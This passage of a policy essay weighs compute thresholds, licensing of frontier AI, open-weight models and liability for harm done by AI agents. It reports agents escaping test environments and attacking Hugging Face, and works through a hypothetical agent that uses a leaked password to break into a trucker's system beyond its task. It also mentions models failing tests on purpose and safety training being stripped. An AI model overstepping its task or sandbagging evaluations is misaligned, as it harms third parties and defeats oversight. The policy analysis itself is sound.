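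Preventing misuse requires licensing many more people than preventing loss of control does. To prevent misuse, a regulator has to reach everyone who might release a dangerous model, because a terrorist can use the tenth such model as easily as the first. To prevent loss of control, it matters most to reach the few leading developers, whose systems are new to everyone and may be more capable than anything available to defend against them.

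### What a compute threshold measures

A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can estimate how much compute a run will use before training starts, and the figure doesn't depend on the brand of chip. It is also easy to convert to dollars. A common Nvidia chip, the H100, performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second in training. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour per chip, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations costs about $17 million.

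Two hypothetical developers each train a model. The first trains Almanac with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, all used to predict text and scientific data. The second trains Courier with only 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, a third of them for prediction and the rest for reinforcement learning, in which Courier practices buying things, writing code and sending email, and is rewarded whenever it completes a task.

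The European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> covers Almanac, which is 20 times above it, but not Courier. If Bengio is right about where goals come from, the threshold covers the wrong system, because Courier got most of its training from rewards for outcomes and Almanac got none. Almanac looks rather like the Scientist AI that LawZero, Bengio's own laboratory, plans to build. LawZero could therefore have to register a system designed to have no goals, while a company could train an agent without registering it.

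Almanac should not be exempt, though. It knows far more than Courier, a terrorist might learn more from it, and someone could connect it to the internet with a program like AutoGPT. Compute roughly measures raw intellectual power, which is another of Bengio's four conditions and is dangerous whoever directs it. But the threshold has little to do with misalignment.

A rule could count reinforcement learning separately. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which include compute thresholds. One would prohibit more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations of post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict, and Courier's reinforcement learning used 40 times that limit. But developers also use post-training to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, so a cap might discourage safety training. It would be a simple improvement to have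 developers report, when they register, how much compute they used to reward each behavior. This would also give Bengio's theory a larger role in the rules than any number he has proposed.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker is the best-known critic of compute thresholds. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that no government had justified its choice of threshold. In her simplest example, developers train two models with equal compute but give only one of them safety training. A threshold treats the two alike, although the one with safety training is much safer.

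Hooker's main evidence is that small models keep catching up. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best scores among those with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, a model from the year before with 22 times as many parameters. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of words and word fragments in the training data, and Meta used far more text, so Falcon took only about five times as much compute. Neither model comes near the European threshold. The comparison is good evidence that a given ability takes less compute every year, but it doesn't show that compute stops mattering among models of the same year.

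Hooker repeated the argument in a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. According to Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, the essay appeared just as the largest cloud companies were committing another $500 billion to AI chips. Frontier models have improved enormously since, which is evidence against the view that scaling would stall. But some of the improvement came from letting models reason for longer when they answer, which supports the narrower claim that training compute explains less than it used to.

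No existing threshold counts the compute that a model uses after training, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). A developer can stay under a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, enlarging a model that somebody else trained, or running a small model for much longer on each question. Goemans, Dan Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such improvements "non-model gains". They cite a new way of combining a model's attempts at an answer, which let a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Better software around a model has a similar effect. So other people might do more damage with Courier than its maker saw in testing.

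Fixed compute thresholds can also cover too many models. Training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold that only the largest model crosses today will be about a thousand times below the largest model in five years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10<sup>26</sup>. Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically each year to cover a top percentage of new models, combined with an index of several measures of risk. This would keep the regulator's workload steadier, but as models grow, the threshold could rise above some that are still dangerous.

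In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter that shows a regulator which models need a closer look. Tests of a model's abilities can then determine what its developer must do. They called the debate over whether capability thresholds are better "misguided", because regulators need both. This answers most of Hooker's complaints about registration, since a developer caught by mistake only has to fill in a form, whereas under a licensing rule it would have to stop work. Bengio's choice to register by compute and license by competence is therefore sensible, but it requires a reliable test of competence. Guha and colleagues doubt that one exists, because researchers have no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk, a model can gain abilities after the test, and a developer could make a model fail on purpose to avoid the rules.

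### What open research would lose

If only license holders may have a model's trained parameters, nobody may post them for the public to download, so Bengio's licensing rule would ban open-weight models above the threshold.

The number of models subject to registration and licensing would depend on how close open models are to the frontier. In a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put the gap at a few months at most.

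No licensing threshold can both exempt the best open-weight models and control a dangerous ability for longer than those models take to catch up with closed ones. Suppose they trail by three months and a government sets the threshold just below today's best closed models. If the gap holds, leading open-weight models will cross the threshold in about three months, and publishing the next one will be illegal. If the government instead keeps raising the threshold to cover only the last two months' progress, open-weight models will stay exempt, but abilities that needed a license in March will be free to download by June. An American law would also stop only American developers from publishing, so American users who wanted a strong open model would have to use a foreign one.

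Users would lose control over the model as well as a free product. The hospital group that uses an agent to manage its waiting lists could run an open model on its own servers, without sending patients' records outside the group. It could also retrain the model on its own procedures, and no supplier could withdraw the model or raise its price.

Safety researchers would lose some of their best material. Outsiders can query a closed model but usually can't examine its internals, compare versions from different stages of training, or remove a safeguard to see what happens. Researchers could test whether reinforcement learning had turned Olmo 3 into a reward-seeker only because its developers had published versions from before and after that training. The experiment bears directly on Bengio's theory of how AI systems come to pursue goals, which is one of the main reasons for licensing, so a strict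 license could make that theory harder to test. Guha and colleagues note that much of what is known about large models comes from research on open ones, and write that if regulators want information, researchers "should be mobilized, not encumbered".

Bengio wanted more safety research and open access to it. His scheme licenses people as well as companies, so a university team could in principle apply to study a powerful model in a secure facility. That would preserve some of the research, but a regulator or a company would decide which doubts about a model were worth investigating.

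Whether academics could still train their own models depends almost entirely on the compute threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed much lower thresholds than any government. Its plan would require developers to declare training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations and would prohibit those above 10<sup>24</sup>, according to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026). The costs below assume the same chip and rental price as before.

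| Threshold in operations | Where it comes from | Approximate cost of a run that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> | Declaration under the institute's plan | $17,000 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Ban under the institute's plan | $1.7 million |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | EU AI Act | $17 million |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | Biden's executive order | $170 million |

A university laboratory with 16 of these chips would reach the lowest threshold in 18 days, while hardly any laboratory would reach the highest. Bengio wants to regulate academic research lightly, which is compatible with the thresholds in the upper two rows. But regulators tend to face pressure to lower a threshold, because as training gets cheaper, they have to lower it to keep control of the same abilities.

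Licensing would mainly delay new companies. If a license took about ten months, as a standard drug review did in 2018, a startup that had matched the best closed model when it applied would be ten months behind when it opened for business. That is longer than the gap between open and closed models. An established company would suffer less, since it could sell its previous model while it waited.

### Can a government enforce it?

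In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licensing would be hard to enforce. People with bad intentions will not apply for a license, so the government would have to find them, probably by making data centers report customers who use a lot of computing power. But training a model to a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $2.3 million in seven years, and the government would have to monitor thousands of customers instead of a dozen. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most.

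In 2026 they put it at a few months. They argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a rival state can match frontier abilities within months, and that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. To keep abilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps even paid access to closed ones, and then keep tightening the rules. They recall that the US government once limited exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. The government later gave up, and encryption now protects online banking.

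They would spend the effort on resilience, which means making society harder to harm regardless of who has the technology. Hospitals, schools and power grids would get help finding security flaws in their software, and companies that make DNA to order would screen the orders. These defenses would still work if a breakthrough made training cheap, whereas a licensing system that depends on training being costly could fail all at once.

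A few months can still help if defenders use them well. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, saying that testing before release might give defenders time to prepare. They see less value in a license because they are thinking mainly of misuse, where the danger comes from whoever eventually gets the technology.

The argument loses some force when the developer's own system causes the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary if it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Bengio's license acts on predicted harm, but it would bypass normal lawmaking only if a president imposed it by decree. And when agents break out of a company's tests and attack somebody else's servers, the company is directly responsible. A frontier license aimed at this danger would have to cover only a handful of easily located firms with enormous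 data centers. Enforcing that is much easier than tracking every copy of a model around the world.

Guha and colleagues worry more about whether a regulator could run a licensing system than about developers fleeing it. The government would have to write the criteria, hire specialists, decide which updates need a new license, and revoke the licenses of powerful companies. The researchers expect firms to design around the rules, as Nvidia did when it responded to American export controls by making a slower chip that fell just below the limit. Even a small share of the models on Hugging Face, which already hosted more than 120,000 when they wrote, could overwhelm a licensing office.

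They also question whether the AI model is the right thing to license. In 2010 the creation of a synthetic organism led to fears that amateurs would make deadly pathogens at home, which didn't happen. They found that Wikipedia gave much the same pointers on causing a pandemic as the chatbots in a widely reported 2023 experiment, and suggested that controlling laboratories and materials might be more effective. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so the comparison with Wikipedia is out of date. The point about laboratories still holds, because someone with perfect instructions would still need a laboratory to carry them out.

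### Who would hold the licenses?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was objecting to *Frontier AI regulation*, a 2023 paper on OpenAI's website that suggested licenses for frontier models. Howard reasons that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that people won't misuse it. He therefore expects regulators who insist on safety to let the public use only a restricted service, such as a chatbot, while a few companies keep the full model. If AI becomes as powerful as the people who fear it say, he argues, those companies will have an overwhelming advantage over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to control them.

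He expected the advantage to grow, because a company can use a full model to build the next one. He thought everyone who wants power would then try to get a model through theft, bribery or blackmail, or by rising to the top of a licensed company or the licensing board. He also thought that enforcing licensing would require surveillance of ordinary people's computers, since gamers own a lot of suitable hardware and could pool it over the internet.

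Howard proposed regulating uses of AI. A government could demand safety checks before anyone connects AI to a chemical laboratory, and punish people who do harm with it. This proposal rests on the claim that developing a model cannot be harmful in itself, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The claim was reasonable in July 2023, and it is still true of a pure predictor like Almanac stored on a disk. It is hard to apply to Courier, which sends email and runs code during training, or to the agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test. Howard could answer that running agents in a test is a use, but then rules on use would have to apply inside the laboratory during development, which is most of what Bengio wants.

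His argument about power is harder to answer. It doesn't depend on any view about AI goals, and it gets stronger as AI gets more capable. Bengio shared the worry. That month he asked the senators how governments could regulate access without leaving power to "a few unelected individuals" or large profit-driven companies, and he raised the danger again later that year in the *Journal of Democracy*.

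Critics also fear regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Sam Altman had proposed licensing to the Senate in May 2023, and Narayanan and Kapoor regarded the lobbying for it as capture already under way. They added that if thousands of products ran on a few approved models, a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it, and a job applicant rejected by one model might be rejected everywhere. Guha and colleagues cite research that links lobbying by physicians to stricter licensing of other health workers. They also warn that licensing may be too expensive for smaller developers, citing Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. An early summary of their work, Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), went further and said that licensing could make the public less safe by hindering useful safety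 research.

Licensing has a mixed record in other fields. A 2015 White House report found that licensing occupations reduces employment in them. But studies, including one of early midwives, found that the quality of care improved when states first began to license health workers. Licensing seems to help most where the work is dangerous and customers can't judge it for themselves. Frontier AI fits that description, but it also has only a few very rich suppliers, who are the most likely to capture a regulator.

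Bengio's remedy was to require that a substantial share of license holders spread the benefits. If a government issued ten licenses and reserved four for public or nonprofit laboratories, companies wouldn't have a monopoly on knowing how frontier systems work, and the regulator could hire people who had never worked for a company. Somebody would have to pay for the laboratories' computing power, because without it they couldn't balance the companies. The rule wouldn't help people who want to download a model, since the four laboratories couldn't publish theirs either.

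His better reply is that power is concentrating even without licenses. In April 2026 he said that the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model called for urgent international cooperation (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*). Anthropic became one of the few companies with such a model through money, chips and skilled staff, not through a license, and it decides who may use the model. Howard compares licensing with a world in which everyone has the full power of AI. Open-weight models come closest to that, but they depend on companies that can afford to train them and may stop giving them away.

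### Narrower licenses

Several proposals would keep part of Bengio's idea while burdening open research less. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. A university could then train whatever it could afford, and a company couldn't escape the rules by splitting a model into smaller pieces. This suits the risk of losing control of AI, which depends more on security and honesty inside the company than on the size of any one model. However, the rules would miss Courier if a startup with twelve employees built it.

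Goemans and colleagues would likewise regulate companies, cloud providers and AI agents as well as models. Rules for cloud providers could indirectly cover the startup, since it probably rents its chips.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system for open-weight models, in which developers could release a model more openly the more evidence they had that it was safe. This would spare low-risk models from restrictions and let outside researchers see others before the public does. But a release at the top tier can't be undone, even if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

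Even if AI systems never pursue goals of their own, Bengio's case for licensing would still hold, because terrorists and thieves could misuse them. But licensing would then have to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, which is what it does worst, and it would have no chance of doing so without restricting open-weight models. If AI systems do pursue their own goals, as Bengio warns they might, a government could start with the handful of companies that train the most capable agents and check how they contain them. This would barely affect open research until open-weight developers began training equally capable agents, which might take only a few months given the current gap.

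## Who should pay when an AI agent does harm that nobody asked for?

An approved model from a licensed company can still hurt somebody, and the victim bears the loss unless a court makes someone else pay. In October 2023, as Insurance Journal reported, Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors asked governments to make companies liable for harms from frontier AI that the companies could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Under this rule, a company would owe nothing for an accident that it had no reason to expect or could not have stopped at a reasonable cost.

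### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

This proposal resembles negligence, the usual rule for accidents in American and English law. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused their loss, and that the loss was of a foreseeable kind. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a famous test of how much care is enough, in a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

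B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident that it would prevent, and L is the loss from that accident.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to "ultrahazardous" activities, which stay dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) gives blasting with dynamite and handling nuclear waste as examples. If a blast throws a rock into a house, the blasting company has to pay for the damage even if it placed the charge perfectly.

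Under product liability, customers and bystanders can sue companies that make or sell defective products. They have to prove a defect but not carelessness. In design cases, many American courts also require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, which makes these cases much closer to negligence than to the strict liability that applies to using dynamite.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made the liability proposal stricter in two ways in the 2024 *Science* version of the paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Developers would be liable for harms that foreseeably follow from deploying powerful systems "whose behavior they cannot predict", so they could not use that unpredictability as a defense. Governments would also hold developers liable if their safety claims later proved false. This second rule comes close to strict liability, because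 even a careful developer can make a claim that turns out to be wrong.

### A break-in that nobody ordered

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of liability rule matters. A furniture wholesaler has 300 late orders, and a purchasing clerk asks the company's AI agent to find a delivery date for each one by Friday. The trucking company that carries the furniture lists only 180 of the dates on its website. The agent finds a former dispatcher's password in a file posted online, logs in to the trucking company's internal system and collects the other 120. Its queries also crash the system for a day. The trucking company loses $300,000 in business and spends $100,000 on an investigation. The developer had trained the agent to refuse requests to hack, but nobody had asked it to hack anything.

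Under negligence, the clerk would almost certainly owe nothing, because a careful clerk wouldn't expect a question about delivery dates to end in a break-in. She could be liable if the agent had shown her the password and she had told it to go ahead. The wholesaler's liability depends on how it set up the agent. If it allowed unrestricted internet access although the developer's manual recommended a list of approved websites, the trucking company can argue that the wholesaler was careless. If it followed the manual, it is hard to say what more a furniture company should have done.

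The developer knows far more about the agent than either of them, and could have added a monitor to block any password that the customer had not supplied. But a court would first have to accept that the developer owes a duty of care to strangers. American courts also often refuse to award damages in negligence for financial losses that involve no injury or property damage. Porcaro notes a similar difficulty with strict liability, since courts have traditionally identified ultrahazardous activities by the risk of physical harm.

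Causation is difficult to prove because an agent may behave differently each time it gets the same request. Suppose the developer reruns the clerk's request 1,000 times and the agent breaks in 30 times, but only 10 times with the monitor switched on. The monitor would have prevented two-thirds of the break-ins, so it would probably have prevented this one, and the trucking company can win. If the monitor only cuts the number from 30 to 20, the chance that it would have prevented this break-in is one in three. The trucking company then loses, because it must show that the monitor would more likely than not have prevented the break-in. On this reasoning, a developer never has to pay damages for leaving out a precaution that would stop fewer than half of the break-ins.

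The trucking company can't run this experiment without access to the model and the logs. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls frontier developers' safety practices often highly opaque and recommends more documentation of how they manage risk. Victims may not even find out whose agent attacked them. OpenAI disclosed its agents' May attacks on a German wiki and on the coding platform RubyGems only after outside researchers uncovered them, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026). The laws of California, New York and Illinois require a report only when an incident causes more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or involves deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. The trucking company's $400,000 is far below the damage threshold, so Bengio's demand that developers report every security incident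 would help people who sue as well as regulators.

Strict liability removes most of these questions, because the trucking company only has to show that the agent broke in and what the break-in cost. Porcaro suggests making the company that hosts the model and the one that uses it jointly liable, so that the victim can collect the whole sum from either. The wholesaler might then have to pay $400,000 despite doing nothing wrong, and recover it from a much richer company.

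| Rule | Clerk | Wholesaler | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Pays only if she approved or ignored the break-in | Pays if it failed to set sensible limits on the agent | Pays if a reasonable precaution would probably have prevented the break-in |
| Strict liability | Does not pay, because her employer answers for her | Pays if the rule covers users of AI | Pays if the rule covers developers or hosts |
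| Product liability | Does not pay | Does not pay, since it only bought the product | Pays if the agent's design was defective |

The choice of rule also affects how much the developer spends on safety. Suppose its agents cause ten break-ins like this one a year, costing other people $4 million. The monitor costs $2 million a year and would prevent eight of them, saving $3.2 million, so leaving it out is negligent. Having a person check every login would prevent the other two but cost $5 million, so a court wouldn't require it, and under a negligence rule the victims bear the remaining $800,000. Under strict liability the developer pays it. The developer still won't hire the checkers, but it might spend $500,000 on better training that a court wouldn't have known to require. It might also stop selling the agent for the riskiest jobs. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that a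 company liable only for negligence has no such reason to do less of a dangerous activity.

Strict liability also spares judges and juries from deciding what counted as responsible AI development at the time, which even researchers dispute. The usual objection is that it makes careful companies pay for other people's mistakes, but a court could reduce the award when the victim was also at fault. The trucking company, for example, left a former employee's password working. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, doubts that negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger to third parties.

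### Could the developer have foreseen it?

Bengio's account of how AI agents pursue goals strengthens the case against the developer. In the furniture case, the clerk asked for dates, and the agent used a stolen password because of tendencies it acquired in training that the developer chose. If a thief had told the agent to break in, the developer could have blamed the thief, since courts often accept that a stranger's deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation.

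Bengio made a similar point in his September 2026 post on lying and cheating agents. He wrote that describing AI systems as seeking things is "not intended to absolve AI developers of accountability", and that the agents' behavior is not inevitable because better governance and a different training framework could correct it. In product liability terms, he was saying that a reasonable alternative design exists. A court would want to see a design that worked, and LawZero has not finished Scientist AI. A lawyer for the trucking company would do better to point to something available now, such as the monitor.

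The same account also gives the developer a defense. If agents find their own ways to reach a goal, the developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen the one that caused the harm. Much then depends on how the court describes the harm. Bengio and others predicted that agents rewarded for finishing tasks would break rules that stood in the way, though nobody predicted that one would use an old dispatcher's password to look up delivery dates for furniture. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so this defense would probably fail.

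Many American states have a comparable rule for dogs, under which an owner is strictly liable for a bite only after learning that the dog is dangerous. The Hugging Face attack is fairly clearly the equivalent of a first bite. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent but that later defendants could not (*When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, 2026). Proving that a company could have anticipated such an attack, he said, "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen." Even OpenAI may struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the attack. Helen Toner, a former member of its board, wrote that it was "just a matter of time" (*The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, 2026).

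A developer could still argue that harm done by an earlier model gave no warning about a new one, particularly if the new model passed tests that its predecessor failed. The *Science* paper's wording would defeat this argument, since the developer knew that it could not predict the model's behavior. But no developer can fully predict a frontier model, so on a broad reading every harm that one causes is foreseeable. Every harm is also preventable, because the developer could have chosen not to release the model. The rule then becomes strict liability, although it is worded as a negligence rule. Courts would have to limit it by asking, as Hand did, whether the benefits of the release justified the risk.

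If AI agents never acquire goals of their own, the break-in could still happen by mistake, since the agent might think the wholesaler was entitled to use the file of passwords. Negligence and product liability would still apply, but developers would have a stronger claim that customers should pay, because more of the harm would come from careless instructions and permissions, which customers control. Strict liability would also have less support, though Porcaro's argument rests on agents' hacking skills and imperfect safeguards and doesn't mention goals.

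### Is an agent like an employee?

Employers must pay for harm their staff do in the course of their work, even if they took every care in hiring and supervising them. Weil, the Houston law professor, pointed out that OpenAI would have been liable if one of its human employees had broken into Hugging Face. Courts do not yet treat AI agents the same way. Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah told AFP that judges have never had to find wrongful intent in anything that isn't human, and probably aren't ready to.

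Extending the employer's rule to agents would easily settle cases like OpenAI's, because the company trained the agents, ran them and set their task. In the furniture case these roles are separate. The agent was seeking information for the wholesaler, so the rule would make the wholesaler pay. That seems a poor result if the tendency to break in came from the developer's training. When a company borrows a worker from another firm, courts often ask which of the two controlled the work, but here the developer controlled the training and the wholesaler controlled the task.

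Criminal law fits even worse. An owner who orders a dog to attack someone is guilty because the owner intended the attack, but *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that this reasoning doesn't apply to OpenAI, which never intended the attack. Stanciuc (2026) says in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main American hacking law also requires proof of intent. Calo thinks prosecutors would at least have to show recklessness. British law has a similar gap. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990, long before autonomous agents, and asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a harmful system should be an offense.

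The victim's own duties are much clearer. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) advises companies that their obligations to report a data breach do not change when the attacker is an AI. The trucking company may therefore have to notify everyone whose address the agent saw, even if it is still unsettled whether anyone is legally responsible for the agent.

### California's suit against OpenAI

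Hugging Face could have tested these questions in court, but its chief executive said after the attack that it would not sue for now. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* includes no claim for compensation for Hugging Face. It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, under the state's unfair competition law, and also relies on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

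These claims let Bonta avoid the question of whether an AI agent can commit a wrong, because the wrong he alleges is OpenAI's own conduct. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, after deliberately leaving out or removing protections that its public models have. He also alleges that the company missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction, whereas Bengio thinks it describes a real danger, but they agree on who is responsible. Bonta argues that OpenAI should have expected harm because it knew its models were unpredictable, which is close to the *Science* paper's reasoning.

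OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. If every laboratory knows about the problem, it is hard for any of them to call the next attack unforeseeable. Following common practice is not a complete defense either. Learned Hand ruled in 1932 that tugboats without weather radios were unseaworthy, even though most tugs did not carry them.

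Private plaintiffs have a harder time suing without an injury of their own. In November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents such as a false tip to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack a university library. Private plaintiffs under that law must show that they lost money or property, but Bonta does not have to. In 2025, a federal judge in Hawaii dismissed a resident's claims about the general dangers of OpenAI's products for lack of standing but let him amend most of them, according to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

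Other suits allege that chatbots harmed people. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Florida accused OpenAI of negligence and also invoked strict liability and public nuisance. These cases may settle whether an AI system counts as a product, which would matter to the trucking company too. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) described such uses of product liability as untested.

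### Bills in Washington and Brussels

Two American proposals offer almost exactly the choice between negligence and strict liability. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would hold a developer liable for failing to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking abilities, Stanciuc reported. Under Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, a developer would have to pay no matter how careful it had been. Trahan wants to make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The trucking company would have to argue about what limits were reasonable under the senators' bill, but not under Trahan's. Bengio's 2023 wording matches the senators' bill, while his later insistence that developers prove their systems safe fits Trahan's better.

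The Trump administration also favors liability, but mainly as an alternative to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reported. This approach works only if existing law makes them liable. Weil warned that an agent might commit what would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) called for three legal changes to make companies liable for their systems' conduct. Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

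The European Union has a new product liability directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026. It counts software as a product, lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and lets judges presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The trucking company could not claim under it, because only individuals can, and not for property they use only for work. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have eased the burden of proof in negligence cases, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

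In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, argues for a new attempt at AI liability rules. Lawmakers are divided on it. One Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### What liability would do to open models

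The developer of an open-weight model can't recall it or add the monitor to every copy after the first break-in. Strangers may retrain the model or connect it to tools that didn't exist when it was released. People the developer has never heard of could bring claims years later.

A free model also brings in no revenue to pay those claims. Suppose 100,000 people use an agent, and each year one copy in 10,000 causes a $400,000 break-in. The claims would total $4 million a year. A company that sells the agent can cover them by charging each customer $40 more a year, but a developer that gives it away can't. A university would probably stop publishing such models, and so might a company whose lawyers could not put an upper limit on the claims.

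In 2024, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li raised this objection to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that was later vetoed. She wrote in *Fortune* that no developer can predict every possible use of a model, and that developers would pull back and act defensively. The objection is strongest against strict liability. Under negligence, a developer who tested the model well and warned users of its known faults would usually have a defense, but might still have to pay for lawyers.

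Lawmakers can limit the original developer's responsibility for modified models. The final version of SB 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible unless someone else spent more than $10 million on further training. This gave open developers little protection, because small changes can make a model dangerous. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. The European directive instead treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control as its maker, regardless of what the change cost.

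A court could also ask whether the modification caused the harm. This is easier to find out for an open model than for a closed one, because anyone can download the original and run the clerk's request on it 1,000 times. If the original breaks in 30 times and the modified version 31 times, the original already had the fault, and its developer should be liable. If the original breaks in only once, the person who modified it should be liable. This rule would discourage developers from publishing agents without testing them for such behavior, but would not make them responsible for everything strangers later do to a model.

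Contracts are of limited help. A closed developer can make the furniture wholesaler promise to repay any damages, but the trucking company never signed the contract and can still sue the developer. The contract only decides whether the developer or the wholesaler finally pays, and a large developer can usually impose its terms on the wholesaler. Open licenses commonly disclaim all responsibility, but they don't bind people who never accepted them either, and an anonymous downloader is unlikely to repay anyone.

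*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a broader shield, protecting developers who join a system of private oversight from lawsuits over users' misuse. This would remove many of the claims that open developers fear, but it would not clearly cover the furniture case, where nobody misused the agent. Legislators could therefore protect developers from liability for misuse and still hold them responsible for tendencies an agent acquires in training, which fits Bengio's view of where the danger lies.

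An exclusion for research would protect universities. The European directive already leaves out free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into its product takes on the liability. But excluding all research would be a mistake, because the exclusion could cover tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It would be safer to exclude publication and contained experiments, and to keep developers liable whenever their agents can reach other people's computers.

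Some agents may have no identifiable operator. The founder of the AI Rights Institute argues that corporate liability can work but does not cover agents without an owner (Lopez (2026), *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*). Someone could start an open-weight agent on a rented server and disappear. The trucking company could then sue only the model's publisher. If the publisher is a university laboratory with $100,000 in its account, the trucking company would be $300,000 short even if it won its full claim in court.

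## Could compulsory insurance make developers more careful?

Compulsory insurance would help people who win in court against a defendant with no money, because the insurer would pay the $300,000 that the university laboratory could not. Bengio also wants it to change how developers behave. When the *Financial Times* reported his call for nuclear-style cover in November 2025, he wrote that such insurance could drive safety standards. When he demanded it in his Security Council speech, he did not say how much cover a developer would need, who would sell it, or who would pay for a disaster larger than the policy.

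### Companies that can't pay

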